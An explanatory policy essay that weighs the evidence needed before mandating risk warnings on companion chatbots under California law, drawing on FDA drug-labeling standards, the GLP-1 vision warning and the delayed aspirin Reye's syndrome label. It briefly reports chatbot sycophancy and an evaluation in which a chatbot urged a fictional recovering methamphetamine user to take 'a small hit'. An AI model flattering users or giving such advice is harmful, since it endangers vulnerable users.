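# What Evidence Should Be Required Before Mandating Risk Warnings on AI Products

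## What is a mandated risk warning, and what would count as evidence for one?

A mandated risk warning is a statement that a product may cause harm, which the law requires the seller to make. Cigarette packs and drug labels have carried such warnings for decades. Legislators are now extending them to artificial intelligence (AI) products, especially companion chatbots. These are AI systems that sustain a human-like social relationship with their users, though the legal definition varies by state. California, for example, requires companies that run companion chatbots to tell users that the chatbots "may not be suitable for some minors."

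The requirement comes from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on October 13, 2025. What the legislature should have known before showing that sentence to millions of people depends partly on what kind of statement the sentence is and partly on what would count as proof.

### Kinds of disclosure

An identity disclosure is a notice that the user is dealing with an AI and not a human. SB 243 also requires one if a chatbot would mislead a reasonable person into thinking it is human. The operator must then give the user, during the conversation, a "clear and conspicuous" notice that the chatbot is "artificially generated and not human." The notice states a fact about the product but does not mention any harm. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares laws passed by twelve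 states and finds the requirement in every one.

A risk warning has a different reader, someone deciding whether to use a product, how to use it, or whether to let a child use it. The suitability sentence barely counts as one. A full risk warning names the harm, as "smoking causes lung cancer" does, but a parent who reads that chatbots may not suit some minors has to guess whether the danger is sexual content, dependence or self-harm. The law firm ZwillGen points out that operators must show the sentence to all users, including adults, and that the law doesn't specify its form or timing. When trade groups complained that disclosures to minors would force platforms to verify ages, staff replied in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025) that the bill required a disclosure to users about minors, not to minors as such. The sentence is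 presumably most useful to parents, but a parent who never opens the app won't see it.

A capability disclosure is a published statement of what a model can do, including dangerous tasks, or of where it fails. Developers put many of these in system cards, which accompany a model's release and report how the developer tested it. Researchers, regulators and companies that build on the model read them, but ordinary users seldom do. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025), the staff analysis for the bill's first hearing, quotes OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o, which reported that some early users had talked to the model as if they had formed a bond with it ("This is our last day together"). OpenAI said these instances appeared benign but needed further study. The staff used them to support a warning on a whole class of products, most of them made by other companies.

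An operator knows whether its product is human, so the truth of an identity disclosure needs no further proof. Its benefit to users does, and that was the central dispute over SB 243. TechNet, a trade association, said that general-purpose models were much less likely to confuse people about what they were. The Assembly committee's staff answered that the bill's main concern was emotional entanglement and that deception was only part of it. But if a "not human" notice is meant to loosen attachments, somebody has to show that it does. The same staff analysis describes a Belgian man who took his own life and who, by press accounts, had come to believe that his chatbot was a real person. The notice contradicts that belief. The analysis also describes a woman, profiled by *The New York Times*, who fell in love with ChatGPT after instructing it to act like a neglectful boyfriend. She can hardly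 have mistaken it for a man, so the notice would tell her nothing new.

### Harm from the product, help from the warning

A legislature that wants to require a warning needs two kinds of evidence. Hazard evidence shows that the product causes the harm, and how often. Warning-effect evidence shows how a given warning affects behavior, harm and trust. A legislature can have strong evidence of one kind and none of the other.

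Suppose a million teenagers use a chatbot, and it causes serious harm to 100 of them that they would otherwise have avoided. Good hazard evidence would establish those 100 cases, but it would be the same whether a warning prevented five of them by leading teenagers to stop in time or prevented none because nobody read it. If the warning also puts off 20,000 teenagers who were getting some comfort or practice from the chatbot, the legislature has to weigh that loss, which the hazard evidence doesn't measure, against the five prevented cases.

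California's lawmakers had evidence of a hazard, though its strength varied. The Senate committee's staff cited news reports of lawsuits over two teenagers: a 17-year-old with autism who began cutting himself while using Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, and Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide at 14 after months of attachment to a chatbot. They also quoted an essay from *MIT Technology Review* on "addictive intelligence." By July the Assembly committee's staff had added the Belgian case, a survey of 1,000 ChatGPT users, and examples of sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter users and agree with them even when the users are wrong. Neither analysis cites a test of the warning, and no one appears to have studied whether parents or teenagers do anything differently after reading that chatbots may not be suitable for some minors.

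Legislative staff acknowledged gaps in the evidence of harm. The Senate analysis noted that existing studies called for more research, and in 2026 the California Senate Judiciary Committee still wrote that the full effects of turning to AI in place of human connection "are unknown." In January 2026 Senator Steve Padilla, SB 243's author, proposed stricter rules on sexual content. An industry coalition, whose letter appears in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026), objected that nobody had yet seen how the original law worked in practice. The law was then less than two weeks old, so the objection was fair, and it applies to the suitability warning as much as to the sexual content rules.

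The state has since ordered some of the missing research. In September 2026, Newsom signed a law named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), leaves the suitability sentence in force. From July 2027, operators must assess the risk of harm to children before they release a new or substantially modified companion chatbot. Operators that admit children must also test, by January 2028 and every two years after that, whether representative samples of children and parents can find and use the safety features. The risk assessments should produce hazard evidence. The tests are only a first step toward warning-effect evidence, because a child who can find a notice may still ignore it. Both will come too late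 to inform the state's decision to require the warning.

### What different studies can show about cause

A case report describes what happened to one person or a few. *Writing a Case Report or Case Series*, a guide for clinicians, says such reports can catch new adverse events early and suggest hypotheses, but should not be used to claim causation or estimate how common a problem is. Chatbot cases are more detailed than most because the logs preserve what the product told the user, but they cannot show what the user would have done without it.

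Cases also lack a denominator. The Assembly analysis puts Character.AI's users at more than 20 million. If people in a group that size died by suicide at about 10 per 100,000 a year, near the worldwide rate, about 2,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot contributed nothing. Character.AI's users differ from the world population in age and much else, so this figure is only a guide to scale. A few terrible cases can therefore be a sound reason to investigate while the frequency of the harm remains unknown.

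Surveys can show how many people use AI companions, but not whether use came before any harm. While SB 243 was pending, Government Technology reported a national survey of 1,060 teenagers by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that supported the bill. It found that 72% had used an AI companion and that 21% did so a few times a week. These figures are evidence of harm only if one assumes that use is harmful. In the survey of 1,000 ChatGPT users, the few who treated the chatbot as a companion reported more loneliness and less social contact. The chatbot may have made them lonely, or lonely people may have sought it out. The same staff analysis cites MIT Media Lab research in which about 12% of users said that loneliness had brought them to companion chatbots, so the second explanation applies to at least some users. As *Biostatistics for Evidence‐Based Medicine* explains, a study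 that looks at people at a single point in time can report associations but cannot determine which came first.

Following the same people over months or years fixes that problem. A cohort study might measure the loneliness of several thousand teenagers before any of them used a companion chatbot, then track who started using one and how each group fared. *Observational birth cohorts for causal and predictive inference* says the design's main strength is that researchers know the exposure came before the outcome. But the results can still be confounded, meaning that a third factor caused both. A teenager whose parents are divorcing may turn to a chatbot in March and become depressed in June, and the divorce could account for both. Researchers can adjust only for the causes they thought to measure.

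A randomized trial accounts for causes nobody measured. Researchers assign people by chance to use the product or not, or to see a warning or not. The groups then differ at the start only by chance, so a later difference larger than chance would explain must come from the assignment. Trials can easily miss rare harm, however. If 1,000 people use a chatbot in a trial and none comes to serious harm, the true rate could still be about 3 in 1,000. At a rate of *p*, the probability that none of *n* people is harmed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops below 5% only when *p* exceeds roughly 3/*n*. Among 20 million users, 3 in 1,000 is 60,000 people. Trials are also short, and no ethics board would let researchers assign vulnerable 14-year-olds to years of intense companionship with a chatbot.

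*When will we have enough evidence to require improvements at the workplace?* describes continuing disagreement over causal evidence, with some researchers accepting only experiments or observational data arranged to imitate one. *Epidemiological Principles in Claims of Causality*, which concerns head injuries in sport, reports that epidemiologists generally accept well-designed cohort and case-control studies as tests of a causal claim. A case-control study compares the past exposure of people who have suffered a harm with that of similar people who have not. Regulators should accept such studies as evidence of a hazard. The case that smoking causes lung cancer rests on them, and a regulator who insisted on a trial would still be unable to act on it.

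The excuse is much weaker for warning-effect evidence. *False Dichotomies and Health Policy Research Designs* argues that randomized trials can address only a small proportion of health policy questions, but how to word an on-screen notice is surely one of them. A platform can show one version to half its users and another version, or none, to the rest, at little expense or risk to anyone. The trial would measure what users do next long before it could measure rare outcomes such as suicide, and even those early results would be more evidence than California had.

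Once a law applies to everybody, researchers can only compare outcomes before and after it took effect. *Navigating grey areas in HIV and mental health implementation science* states that this simple comparison gives the law's effect only if nothing else was changing over the same period. A comparison group, such as a state without the law, helps. So does an interrupted time series, in which researchers model the trend before the law and attribute later departures from that trend to the law, as *its2s* describes.

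SB 243 is a poor subject for either method. The suitability sentence, the "not human" notice and a duty to refer suicidal users to crisis services all took effect together, so a fall in self-harm could come from any of them, or from an update to the models. The official data will not help much. Operators' first annual reports, due from July 2027, will count the crisis referrals they issued in 2026, when the law was already in force, so there will be no earlier trend to compare with. A rising count could also mean either more users in distress or better detection of the same number.

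Unlike all of these, capability evaluations study the model and not its users. Evaluators test whether a model can perform a given task, such as helping a novice with laboratory work. Related evaluations test how a model tends to behave. In one that the Assembly staff cited, researchers had a chatbot advise a fictional taxi driver who was trying to give up methamphetamine, and it urged him to take "a small hit" to get through the week. The result proves that a chatbot can give such an answer, but not how often real users receive one or how many act on it. A test that finds no problem proves even less, because the evaluators may have asked the wrong way. But developers can run evaluations before release, when there are no cases to report and no users to survey.

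### Over-warning and under-warning

A legislature's evidentiary standard is the mix of these, in kind and amount, that it requires before it imposes a warning. Any standard will sometimes lead to one of two errors. Over-warning means warning of risks that are unproven or trivial, or warning in a way that deters beneficial use. Under-warning means omitting, delaying or understating a warning about a real risk. A legislature that demands more proof will over-warn less and under-warn more. Better studies can reduce both errors, but they take years, and waiting for them is under-warning if the risk turns out to be real. Critics have faulted US drug labels for both over-warning and under-warning.

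The harm from too few warnings is easier to see than the harm from too many, because its victims are identifiable and their parents testify. The Senate analysis acknowledges that companion chatbots can, at their best, improve social skills and ease loneliness, but a teenager who might have benefited from one and stayed away will not testify at a hearing. Newsom had this kind of loss in mind in 2025 when he vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill that he feared would amount to a ban on minors' use of chatbots. A warning deters far fewer people than a ban does, but the people it deters can lose the same kind of benefit.

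The warning sentence in SB 243 may make both errors. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told the Senate committee that the disclosure assumed every companion chatbot to be a risk to minors, when the risk depends on how a developer builds and trains each one. On that view, the warning is unnecessary for the parent of a child who rehearses conversations with a well-designed bot, and too mild for the parent of a child who has begun to confide suicidal thoughts to a badly designed one, since it doesn't mention suicide.

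## How much evidence does US drug law require before a warning?

US drug law requires different amounts of evidence for different warnings, depending mostly on how much of the prescribing decision each one leaves to the doctor. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves every prescription drug's label, a long document for doctors and pharmacists. One section warns of hazards, and another lists contraindications, the situations in which nobody should use the drug. Some labels also carry a boxed warning, the most prominent kind, often called a black-box warning.

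### What each kind of statement needs

*21 CFR § 201.57* (2017) requires a drug's manufacturer to add an ordinary warning "as soon as" there is "reasonable evidence of a causal association" between the drug and a clinically significant hazard. The manufacturer may not wait for proof that the drug is the cause.

FDA's *Warnings and Precautions, Contraindications, and Boxed Warning Sections of Labeling* (2011), which is nonbinding guidance for manufacturers, classifies a reaction as clinically significant if it results in death, hospitalization, lasting incapacity or a birth defect. A milder reaction also qualifies if it would affect what a doctor prescribes, which depends on the illness. For example, nausea may deserve a warning on a hay fever drug but not on a cancer drug.

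A contraindication requires more evidence than a warning. The risk must clearly outweigh any possible benefit, and the hazard must be known, not theoretical. For reactions that patients have already had, FDA ordinarily also expects a well-established causal link. The higher bar makes sense because doctors can still prescribe a drug that carries a mistaken warning, while a mistaken contraindication directs them to withhold it from a whole group of patients. When it rewrote its labeling rules, FDA (2006) also argued that listing hypothetical hazards makes the contraindications section less useful. If a manufacturer knows of no contraindications, the section must state "None."

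The tests for a boxed warning mainly concern how serious or avoidable the harm is. The regulation lets FDA put a box around contraindications or serious warnings, particularly those that involve death or serious injury. The evidence must ordinarily be clinical, though serious toxicity in animals can be enough. FDA's guidance describes three uses for the box: to mark a reaction so serious, relative to the drug's benefit, that doctors must weigh it before prescribing; a serious reaction that doctors can prevent or reduce, for instance by monitoring patients; or a drug approved only with restrictions on its distribution or use. None of these uses requires stronger proof of causation than an ordinary warning does, so a box can rest on fairly modest causal evidence if the harm is serious enough.

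FDA also allows warnings about "anticipated" reactions, which nobody has yet observed with the drug, on two grounds. One is that the drug's pharmacology, chemistry or class makes the reaction likely. For example, a drug that greatly prolongs the QT interval, a measure of the heart's electrical cycle, is likely to cause a dangerous disturbance of heart rhythm, so the label can warn of it before the first case. The other is animal data that raise substantial concern, such as evidence of birth defects. Either way, if the reaction matters to prescribers, FDA wants the label to acknowledge that no one has seen it with this drug. A contraindication needs supporting data, but an anticipated reaction can justify one if the risk outweighs any benefit and either the reaction is highly likely or the animal data are troubling enough.

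### The seven factors, applied to one class of drugs

FDA suggests seven factors for judging whether evidence of causation is reasonable. These factors can point in different directions, as they did in its November 2026 decision on GLP-1 drugs, a class that includes Ozempic and Wegovy. FDA (2026) required every manufacturer in the class to warn of a "potential increased risk" of non-arteritic anterior ischemic optic neuropathy (NAION), in which reduced blood flow to the optic nerve causes sudden, painless, and sometimes permanent loss of vision in one eye.

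The frequency of reports is one factor. *GLP-1 RAs and rare vision disorder*, from Australia's drug regulator, the TGA, lists 36 reported cases of NAION, a type of optic nerve damage: 23 with semaglutide (the drug in Ozempic and Wegovy), 10 with tirzepatide and 3 with liraglutide. These counts depend on how many people take each drug as well as how dangerous it is. According to Pharmacy Times' *FDA Requires Class-Wide GLP-1 RA Labeling Changes for Potential NAION Risk* (2026), FDA found its own reports hard to interpret because many people who take these drugs already have diabetes, high blood pressure or sleep apnea, which are risk factors for NAION.

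FDA also compares the rate of the event in the drug and control groups of controlled trials. Individual trials of GLP-1 drugs had few cases or none, so FDA pooled 126 of them, with 134,253 patients. It found 15 probable cases, 10 of them in patients on the drugs. That is 6.4 cases per 100,000 person-years on the drugs (a person-year is one person followed for one year), against 3.8 in the comparison groups. The GLP-1 groups accounted for about 54% of the follow-up time, so if the drugs had no effect, about eight of the 15 cases should have occurred in those groups. Ten or more would occur there by chance about one time in four, so this comparison is weak evidence on its own.

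A dose-response relationship, in which larger doses cause more harm, would have strengthened the case, as would a known mechanism. Neither Pharmacy Times nor The Medical Letter's *New Warning for GLP-1 Receptor Agonists* (2026) reports a dose-response relationship in its account of FDA's review. FDA's review of animal data found no mechanism, and The Medical Letter says only that a rapid fall in blood sugar may play a part.

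Timing is another factor. FDA's cohort study followed patients from the day they started a drug, so the drug came before any new eye injury. But the injury, NAION, also occurs in people who take no GLP-1 drug, at 2.3 to 10.2 cases per 100,000 a year among adults over 50, so timing alone is weak evidence that the drug caused it.

Dechallenge (stopping the drug to see whether the reaction fades) and rechallenge (restarting it to see whether the reaction returns) were of little use here. Both work well for a rash, but NAION can destroy vision permanently. Failure to recover after stopping the drug therefore doesn't show whether the drug was the cause, and no responsible doctor would restart it to see whether it damages the other eye.

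The remaining factor is whether related drugs cause the same event. Doctors have reported NAION with every GLP-1 drug now on the market, which helps explain why the warning covers the whole class, including orforglipron, which FDA approved only in 2026. However, McCormick (2026), a physician advising patients in *The new warning about GLP-1 medications and vision loss (NAION)*, notes that semaglutide seems to have the strongest signal.

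FDA presents the seven factors as some of those to consider, and in this case much of the evidence came from observational studies outside the list. The inquiry began with a July 2024 study at a single institution, in which people with type 2 diabetes on semaglutide had about four times the risk of NAION of those on other drugs. FDA's cohort, drawn from its Sentinel network of health data, showed a smaller increase. People starting GLP-1 drugs had a rate 43% higher than people starting DPP-4 inhibitors, another kind of diabetes drug, with a confidence interval from 2% to 101%. Their rate was 19% higher than that of people starting SGLT-2 inhibitors, a third kind, but that difference could have been due to chance. U.S. Medicine's *Absolute Incidence Is Low, but Risk Is Significant* describes a study of veterans that found a larger difference, with NAION in 0.29% of those who started semaglutide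 and 0.13% of those who started an SGLT-2 inhibitor.

FDA required the warning even though the mechanism was unknown and chance could explain the trial results, because several observational studies pointed to the same risk and the harm was serious. In *FDA Adds Optic Neuropathy Warning to GLP-1 RA Drug Labels*, the ophthalmologist Weinberg (2026) wrote that the causal relationship "remains tenuous" but considered the decision reasonable. Those views are compatible under a standard of reasonable evidence. The possible number of cases also matters. According to U.S. Medicine, 15 million American adults take semaglutide. If the excess in the trials were real and applied to all of them, it would mean about 390 additional cases a year.

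FDA took 28 months after the first study to order the warning, even though a rule requires a warning as soon as there is reasonable evidence.

### What the text has to contain

FDA's guidance also covers the wording of warnings. It calls for a numerical estimate of the risk where manufacturers know it and doctors need it. FDA discourages "rare," "infrequent" and "frequent" because readers interpret them differently, and prefers a defined range, such as fewer than 1 in 500. The description should include who is at greater risk, how to prevent or treat the reaction, and any uncertainty, including about whether the drug is the cause.

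The FDA cites "use with caution" as an example of uninformative advice and suggests naming an action instead, such as lowering the dose or monitoring more often. The GLP-1 warning mostly follows this advice. It calls the risk "potential" and tells doctors to have patients report sudden vision loss immediately, to refer suspected cases to an ophthalmologist, and to consider stopping the drug if NAION develops. California's suitability sentence doesn't name the harm, give a rate, or recommend an action.

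Manufacturers often fall short of the guidance on numbers. *The problem with black box warnings* (gutsandgrowth, 2015) summarizes a study in which Elraiyah and colleagues examined 70 boxed warnings on the top 200 drugs. Only 27% included an estimate of how likely the harm was, and 11% included a confidence interval for it. The regulation requires the rate only if it is known, and sometimes it isn't. But a doctor who reads a box with no number learns that a serious harm is possible and can't tell whether it happens to one patient in 50 or one in 50,000.

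All of these requirements concern the hazard and how to describe it. Neither the regulation nor the guidance requires evidence that a warning will change what doctors do. When FDA redesigned the label format, it used focus groups and a national survey of physicians, but these only showed how doctors read labels in general. In 2019, the Duke-Margolis Center for Health Policy's *A Framework for Evaluating the Impact of Prescription Drug Postmarketing Safety Labeling* was still proposing ways to measure what labeling changes achieve. Drug law therefore offers legislators a developed standard for evidence of a hazard, but almost no standard for evidence of a warning's effects.

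### Changing a label after approval

Trials before approval miss rare harms, so the label has to change as evidence accumulates. *Dissemination of Risk Information* (Gianutsos, 2026), a review for pharmacists, cites a study of 222 drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Those drugs later led to 61 boxed warnings, 59 safety communications and three withdrawals, and the median time from approval to the first of these events was 4.2 years.

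A manufacturer normally needs FDA's approval to change a drug's label, but under the "changes being effected" rule it can add or strengthen a warning as soon as FDA receives its application. The Justice Department's brief in *Wyeth v. Levine* gave FDA's view that the rule covers only newly discovered risks, with sufficient evidence that the drug causes them. FDA can later reject the change and order the company to stop distributing the drug with the new label. Gianutsos notes that a company cannot add a boxed warning this way, because boxed warnings need approval in advance.

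FDA can also start the change. Until 2007 it had to negotiate with companies over new warnings, backed by the threat of drastic steps such as withdrawing approval. Congress then gave it the power to order a safety labeling change based on new information about a serious risk. That information can come from trials, adverse event reports, published research or a new analysis of old data. The company has 30 days to propose new wording or explain why it thinks no change is needed. If the two still disagree after discussion, FDA can issue an order. The statute left manufacturers responsible for keeping their labels up to date, so a company can't excuse a missing warning by pointing out that FDA never ordered one.

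The California legislature, by contrast, wrote its suitability sentence into the statute. If better evidence shows that the sentence is too weak, too broad or wrong, the legislature has to pass another law to change it.

### When the company says FDA would have refused

State courts add pressure to warn, because patients can sue a manufacturer there for failing to warn them. The company may argue in defense that federal law made the warning impossible, since federal law preempts, or overrides, state law when a company cannot obey both. The U.S. Supreme Court made that defense difficult in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). Diana Levine, a musician, lost her forearm to gangrene after an injection of Phenergan, an anti-nausea drug, and argued that the label should have warned more strongly against the method of injection. The Court held that Wyeth could have strengthened the warning without waiting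 for FDA, and that only "clear evidence" that FDA would have rejected the change could have protected the company.

A decade later, in *Merck Sharp & Dohme Corp. v. Albrecht* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court explained what counts as clear evidence. According to Justia's *Merck Sharp & Dohme Corp. v. Albrecht* (2019), the risk of unusual thigh fractures from Fosamax, an osteoporosis drug, was speculative when FDA approved the drug in 1995. Stronger evidence came later, and FDA ordered a warning in 2011. Patients who had suffered fractures sued. To win on preemption, the Court held, Merck had to show that it had fully informed FDA of the reasons for the warning and that FDA had then told Merck it would not approve one. A judge, not a jury, decides whether Merck has shown this.

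Merck had proposed a warning in 2008, but FDA rejected it, objecting that the stress fractures in Merck's text might not be the same as the unusual fractures in the medical literature. This left unclear whether FDA was rejecting the warning or only its wording. A federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that preemption requires a record that is "abundantly clear," as the law firm Dechert reports, and that FDA's letter was too ambiguous. Merck (2025) asked the Supreme Court to review what it called a "heavy" presumption against preemption. The Court declined, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fosamax Warning Label Dispute Won't Get Renewed High Court Look* (2025).

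The preemption defense exists partly because of over-warning. Patients sue over missing warnings, but few sue because an excessive warning put them off a useful drug, so a company that fears juries has reason to list every conceivable hazard. In its 2006 rule, FDA complained that labels had grown so long and complex that doctors struggled to find the critical information. It also argued that exaggerating a risk could discourage beneficial use, and that its labeling decisions should set a maximum as well as a minimum for warnings. The *Wyeth* majority refused to defer to that argument. Companies keep a narrower protection, under which a state can't punish them for omitting a warning that FDA refused after seeing the full evidence. A company in doubt does best to propose the warning and let FDA reject it. This favors warning but leaves FDA to filter out weak warnings.

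### Imposing and removing boxed warnings

Critics say the evidence standard is unpredictable for boxed warnings, the most prominent kind. Gianutsos writes that a boxed warning is a regulatory judgment with no objective or systematic threshold. FDA weighs trials, post-approval reports, plausible mechanisms and expert opinion, but publishes no rule for combining them. *A time-indexed reference standard of adverse drug reactions*, which covers safety labeling changes in general, notes that FDA doesn't document how it gets from the evidence to the decision.

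Droperidol shows how a warning with disputed support can remain because nobody will pay to test it. Doctors had used the drug against postoperative nausea since 1970, usually at 0.625 to 1.25 mg. In 2001 FDA required a boxed warning about fatal heart rhythm problems, and hospitals largely stopped using it. Critics pointed out that most of the patients who died had received 25 to 250 mg. FDA replied that the warning applied only to the doses on the label, which started at 2.5 mg, and that it had no data to judge smaller ones. That position was defensible on its own terms. FDA asked the manufacturer for more studies or an extensive literature review, but the manufacturer said it couldn't afford them, and the warning stayed.

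Removing a black box warning can take more evidence than imposing one. *Researchers Call for Transparency When Black Box Warnings Are Removed* (Mezher, 2016) describes two cases in which Yeh, Sarpatwari and Kesselheim found this. FDA refused to remove the warning on varenicline, a smoking cessation drug, based on five short observational studies alone, but removed it in 2016 after a large trial. It removed the warning on the diabetes drug Avandia after an independent analysis of a large randomized trial. The three researchers defend the imbalance, arguing that FDA has to act quickly when a danger emerges and that repeated reversals would confuse doctors and patients. They also want FDA to publish guidelines for removing warnings and explain each decision.

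The case for acting quickly is strong, but a high bar for removal makes mistaken warnings last longer, which makes it riskier to impose one on weak evidence. FDA added 65 boxed warnings in a decade and removed nine, according to *Safety of up to 140 Daily Applications of Recombinant Human Platelet‐Derived Growth Factor*. The ratio doesn't prove that the bar is too high, since most of the warnings may be right. Outsiders can't tell whether the bar is too high without published criteria.

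The bar is not always high, either. In November 2025 FDA began removing statements about heart disease, breast cancer and dementia from the boxed warnings on menopausal hormone therapy. It had imposed the warning in 2003 after a study of more than 16,000 women. FDA cited a comprehensive review of the scientific literature, and Gianutsos lists the agency's objections to the original study, including that the women's average age was 63, more than a decade past the typical age of menopause. But an epidemiologist he cites observed that FDA had no new information and was reassessing the balance of risk and benefit. Public Citizen's Worst Pills, Best Pills objected that FDA had started the changes without a formal advisory committee meeting, where independent experts would have examined the evidence.

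## What did late drug warnings cost?

FDA has sometimes warned on disputed evidence, as with droperidol, but it has also warned years after its own experts found the evidence strong enough. In June 1982 the US government decided that aspirin should carry a warning about Reye's syndrome, a rare childhood illness. The warning did not become mandatory until 1986, and hundreds more children developed the syndrome in the meantime.

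Reye's syndrome mostly strikes children recovering from flu or chickenpox. It begins with vomiting and lethargy and can progress quickly to convulsions and coma. In its 1982 *Surgeon General's Advisory on the Use of Salicylates and Reye Syndrome*, the Centers for Disease Control (CDC) estimated 600 to 1,200 US cases a year and reported that 20% to 30% of patients died.

### Aspirin, 1980 to 1986

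The first substantial evidence came from case-control studies. *Reye's syndrome and salicylate use* (1980) compared seven patients with 16 classmates who had also been ill during a flu outbreak but had not developed the syndrome. All seven patients had taken salicylates, the drug group that includes aspirin. A Michigan study, *Aspirin as a Risk Factor in Reye's Syndrome* (1982), found that 24 of 25 patients had taken aspirin, against 34 of 46 similar children without the syndrome. Since parents give more aspirin to children with higher fevers, the study also compared children with similar fevers. The gap remained, with aspirin taken by all 14 patients and 14 of the 19 other children.

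These studies were small, and the Michigan one relied on what parents remembered months later. CDC therefore advised only caution in November 1980. A year later, a panel of outside experts reviewed four state studies and called the evidence of an association strong. Federal appeals judge J. Skelly Wright wrote in *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. Commissioner, Food & Drug Administration* (1984) that the panel noted possible flaws but thought them unlikely to explain such strong and consistent results. The panel advised avoiding aspirin, where possible, in children with chickenpox or suspected flu.

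Aspirin makers demanded firmer proof. In January 1982, representatives of Schering-Plough, which made a children's aspirin, threatened to sue the American Academy of Pediatrics over a newsletter item about the risk of Reye's syndrome, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Aspirin-Reye's Chronology* (1987). The academy pulled the item and sent out an advisory the next month. The company then wrote to thousands of pediatricians that there was "no valid scientific data" directly linking aspirin to the syndrome. An industry-sponsored article suggested instead that early symptoms of the syndrome led parents to give more aspirin.

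FDA audited the raw data from three of the state studies and found in its own analysis that they supported the association. In June 1982 a committee of the pediatricians' academy advised against aspirin for these illnesses, while acknowledging that it had "less than absolute proof," in a passage reprinted in RCPCH's *Trustees Report* (2020). The same month Richard Schweiker, the Secretary of Health and Human Services, ordered FDA to require a label. In September he signed a proposed rule for a label that would have named Reye's syndrome and told people under 16 with flu or chickenpox not to take aspirin unless a doctor directed it.

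Opponents argued on the television program The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, in *Aspirin Warning*, that the studies were flawed and that the label would undermine confidence in a drug used for nearly a century. In November the academy's executive board asked the government to delay the label until the evidence was more conclusive. The board was under strong pressure from the Committee on the Care of Children, a group of pediatricians funded by two aspirin makers. The current and former chairmen of the academy's expert committee resigned in protest. Ten days after the board's statement, Schweiker withdrew the rule and called for new studies.

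The government began a pilot study in February 1984. Researchers compared 29 Reye syndrome patients with 143 other children. They found the other children in four ways so that a quirk in one comparison group would not decide the result. CDC's *Reye Syndrome* for 1984 reported that 97% of the patients had taken salicylates, compared with 23% to 59% of the children in the comparison groups. The Institute of Medicine, which was advising on the study, recommended in January 1985 that the government take protective steps before the full study was finished.

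Margaret Heckler, Schweiker's successor, responded by asking manufacturers to add labels voluntarily. In October FDA's *Aspirin Relabeled* (1985) reported that 58% of children's aspirin on store shelves carried one, but the usual wording told parents only to consult a physician and did not mention Reye's syndrome. The Aspirin Foundation, a trade group, objected in its letter *Reye's Syndrome and Salicylates* that the government had designed the pilot to test methods and should not draw conclusions from it. Heckler approved a mandatory warning at the end of 1985, and it took effect in mid-1986.

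Researchers had hoped to collect 100 or 200 cases for the full study, but the overseeing committee stopped it at 27 because the evidence was already overwhelming. The industry still wanted more proof, and the foundation's president asked for 200 cases. The chief researcher estimated that finding even 100 suitable cases would take at least six years, if it was possible at all, because the warnings had led parents to give up aspirin and the disease was disappearing.

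### How many deaths did the delay cause?

The table gives the number of Reye's syndrome cases that doctors and hospitals reported to CDC. The figures come from *Reye's Syndrome in the United States from 1981 through 1997* (Belay, Bresee and colleagues, 1999) and from CDC's annual reports, including *Reye Syndrome* for 1985 and *Reye Syndrome Surveillance* for 1987 and 1988. Each year starts the previous December, and the counts for 1984, 1985 and 1988 are preliminary.

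| Year | Reported cases | State of the warnings |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 555 | CDC advises caution in the last month |
| 1984 | 190 | Public advisories, but no label |
| 1985 | 91 | Voluntary labels |
| 1986 | about 100 | Mandatory label from mid-year |
| 1987 | 36 | Mandatory label |
| 1988 | 20 | Mandatory label |
| 1994–1997 | 2 or fewer a year | Mandatory label |

Most of the decline came before the mandatory label. The table somewhat overstates this early decline, because 1980 was a peak and counts in the late 1970s ranged from about 250 to 550, partly depending on which strain of flu was circulating. But Soumerai, Ross-Degnan and Kahn (1992), in *Effects of Professional and Media Warnings About the Association Between Aspirin Use*, found that cases dropped suddenly in 1982, when newspapers and medical journals began to cover the link heavily. Parents could learn of the risk from a doctor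 or the evening news without a label, and they could easily switch to acetaminophen (Tylenol). The fight over the label probably helped by keeping the story in the papers.

News coverage reached some groups better than others. From 1981 to 1984, cases fell only among children under 10. Among patients aged 10 to 19, who may take aspirin without asking a parent, cases rose in 1984. A warning on the package might have helped those patients most.

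The best-documented estimate of deaths during the delay comes from Sidney Wolfe, director of the Health Research Group at Public Citizen, a consumer organization that had petitioned FDA for the label and sued over the delay. In March 1985 he told a House subcommittee that there had been more than 610 cases and 175 deaths since the start of 1982. He called them all preventable because almost all the children had taken aspirin. His count overestimates the deaths a label would have prevented, since some of the children fell ill before anyone had proposed one and some parents would not have read or obeyed it. A figure of almost 200 deaths, which the Center for Regulatory Effectiveness' *Source Watch* (2016) quotes and disputes, comes with no explanation of how it was calculated.

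A rough calculation gives a lower figure. If Schweiker had not withdrawn the rule, labels might have reached packages by the winter of 1983–84. CDC recorded about 380 cases over the next three years. Cases fell by about 64% between 1986 and 1987, the first full year of mandatory labels. If earlier labels had reduced cases by the same proportion, about 240 fewer children would have fallen ill and, at a fatality rate of 30%, about 70 fewer would have died. Crediting labels with the whole decline in 1987 is generous, but CDC acknowledged that doctors did not report every case, so the true number could be higher.

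### Why the aspirin label took four years

A lower legal standard would not have helped much, because the statute already required a warning against use by children where such use "may be dangerous to health." FDA's scientific advisers had concluded in May 1982 that the evidence justified warning parents and doctors. But in December 1982 FDA argued that evidence of a potential risk could justify public education without justifying a label change. The government kept advising parents to avoid a product whose package did not mention the danger. If FDA had held the label to the same standard as the advice, the rule could have gone ahead in 1982.

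FDA had examined the raw data by then, so neither hidden data nor slow analysis explains the rest of the delay. The agency also had the legal power to require the label, but the law set no firm deadline, and outsiders could do little to force a decision. When the appeals court ruled on Public Citizen's lawsuit in 1984, Judge Wright called the pace "unreasonably dilatory" and found the signs of industry pressure troubling. He still held that the court could not order the label before FDA had finished deciding, and he sent the question of delay back to the lower court.

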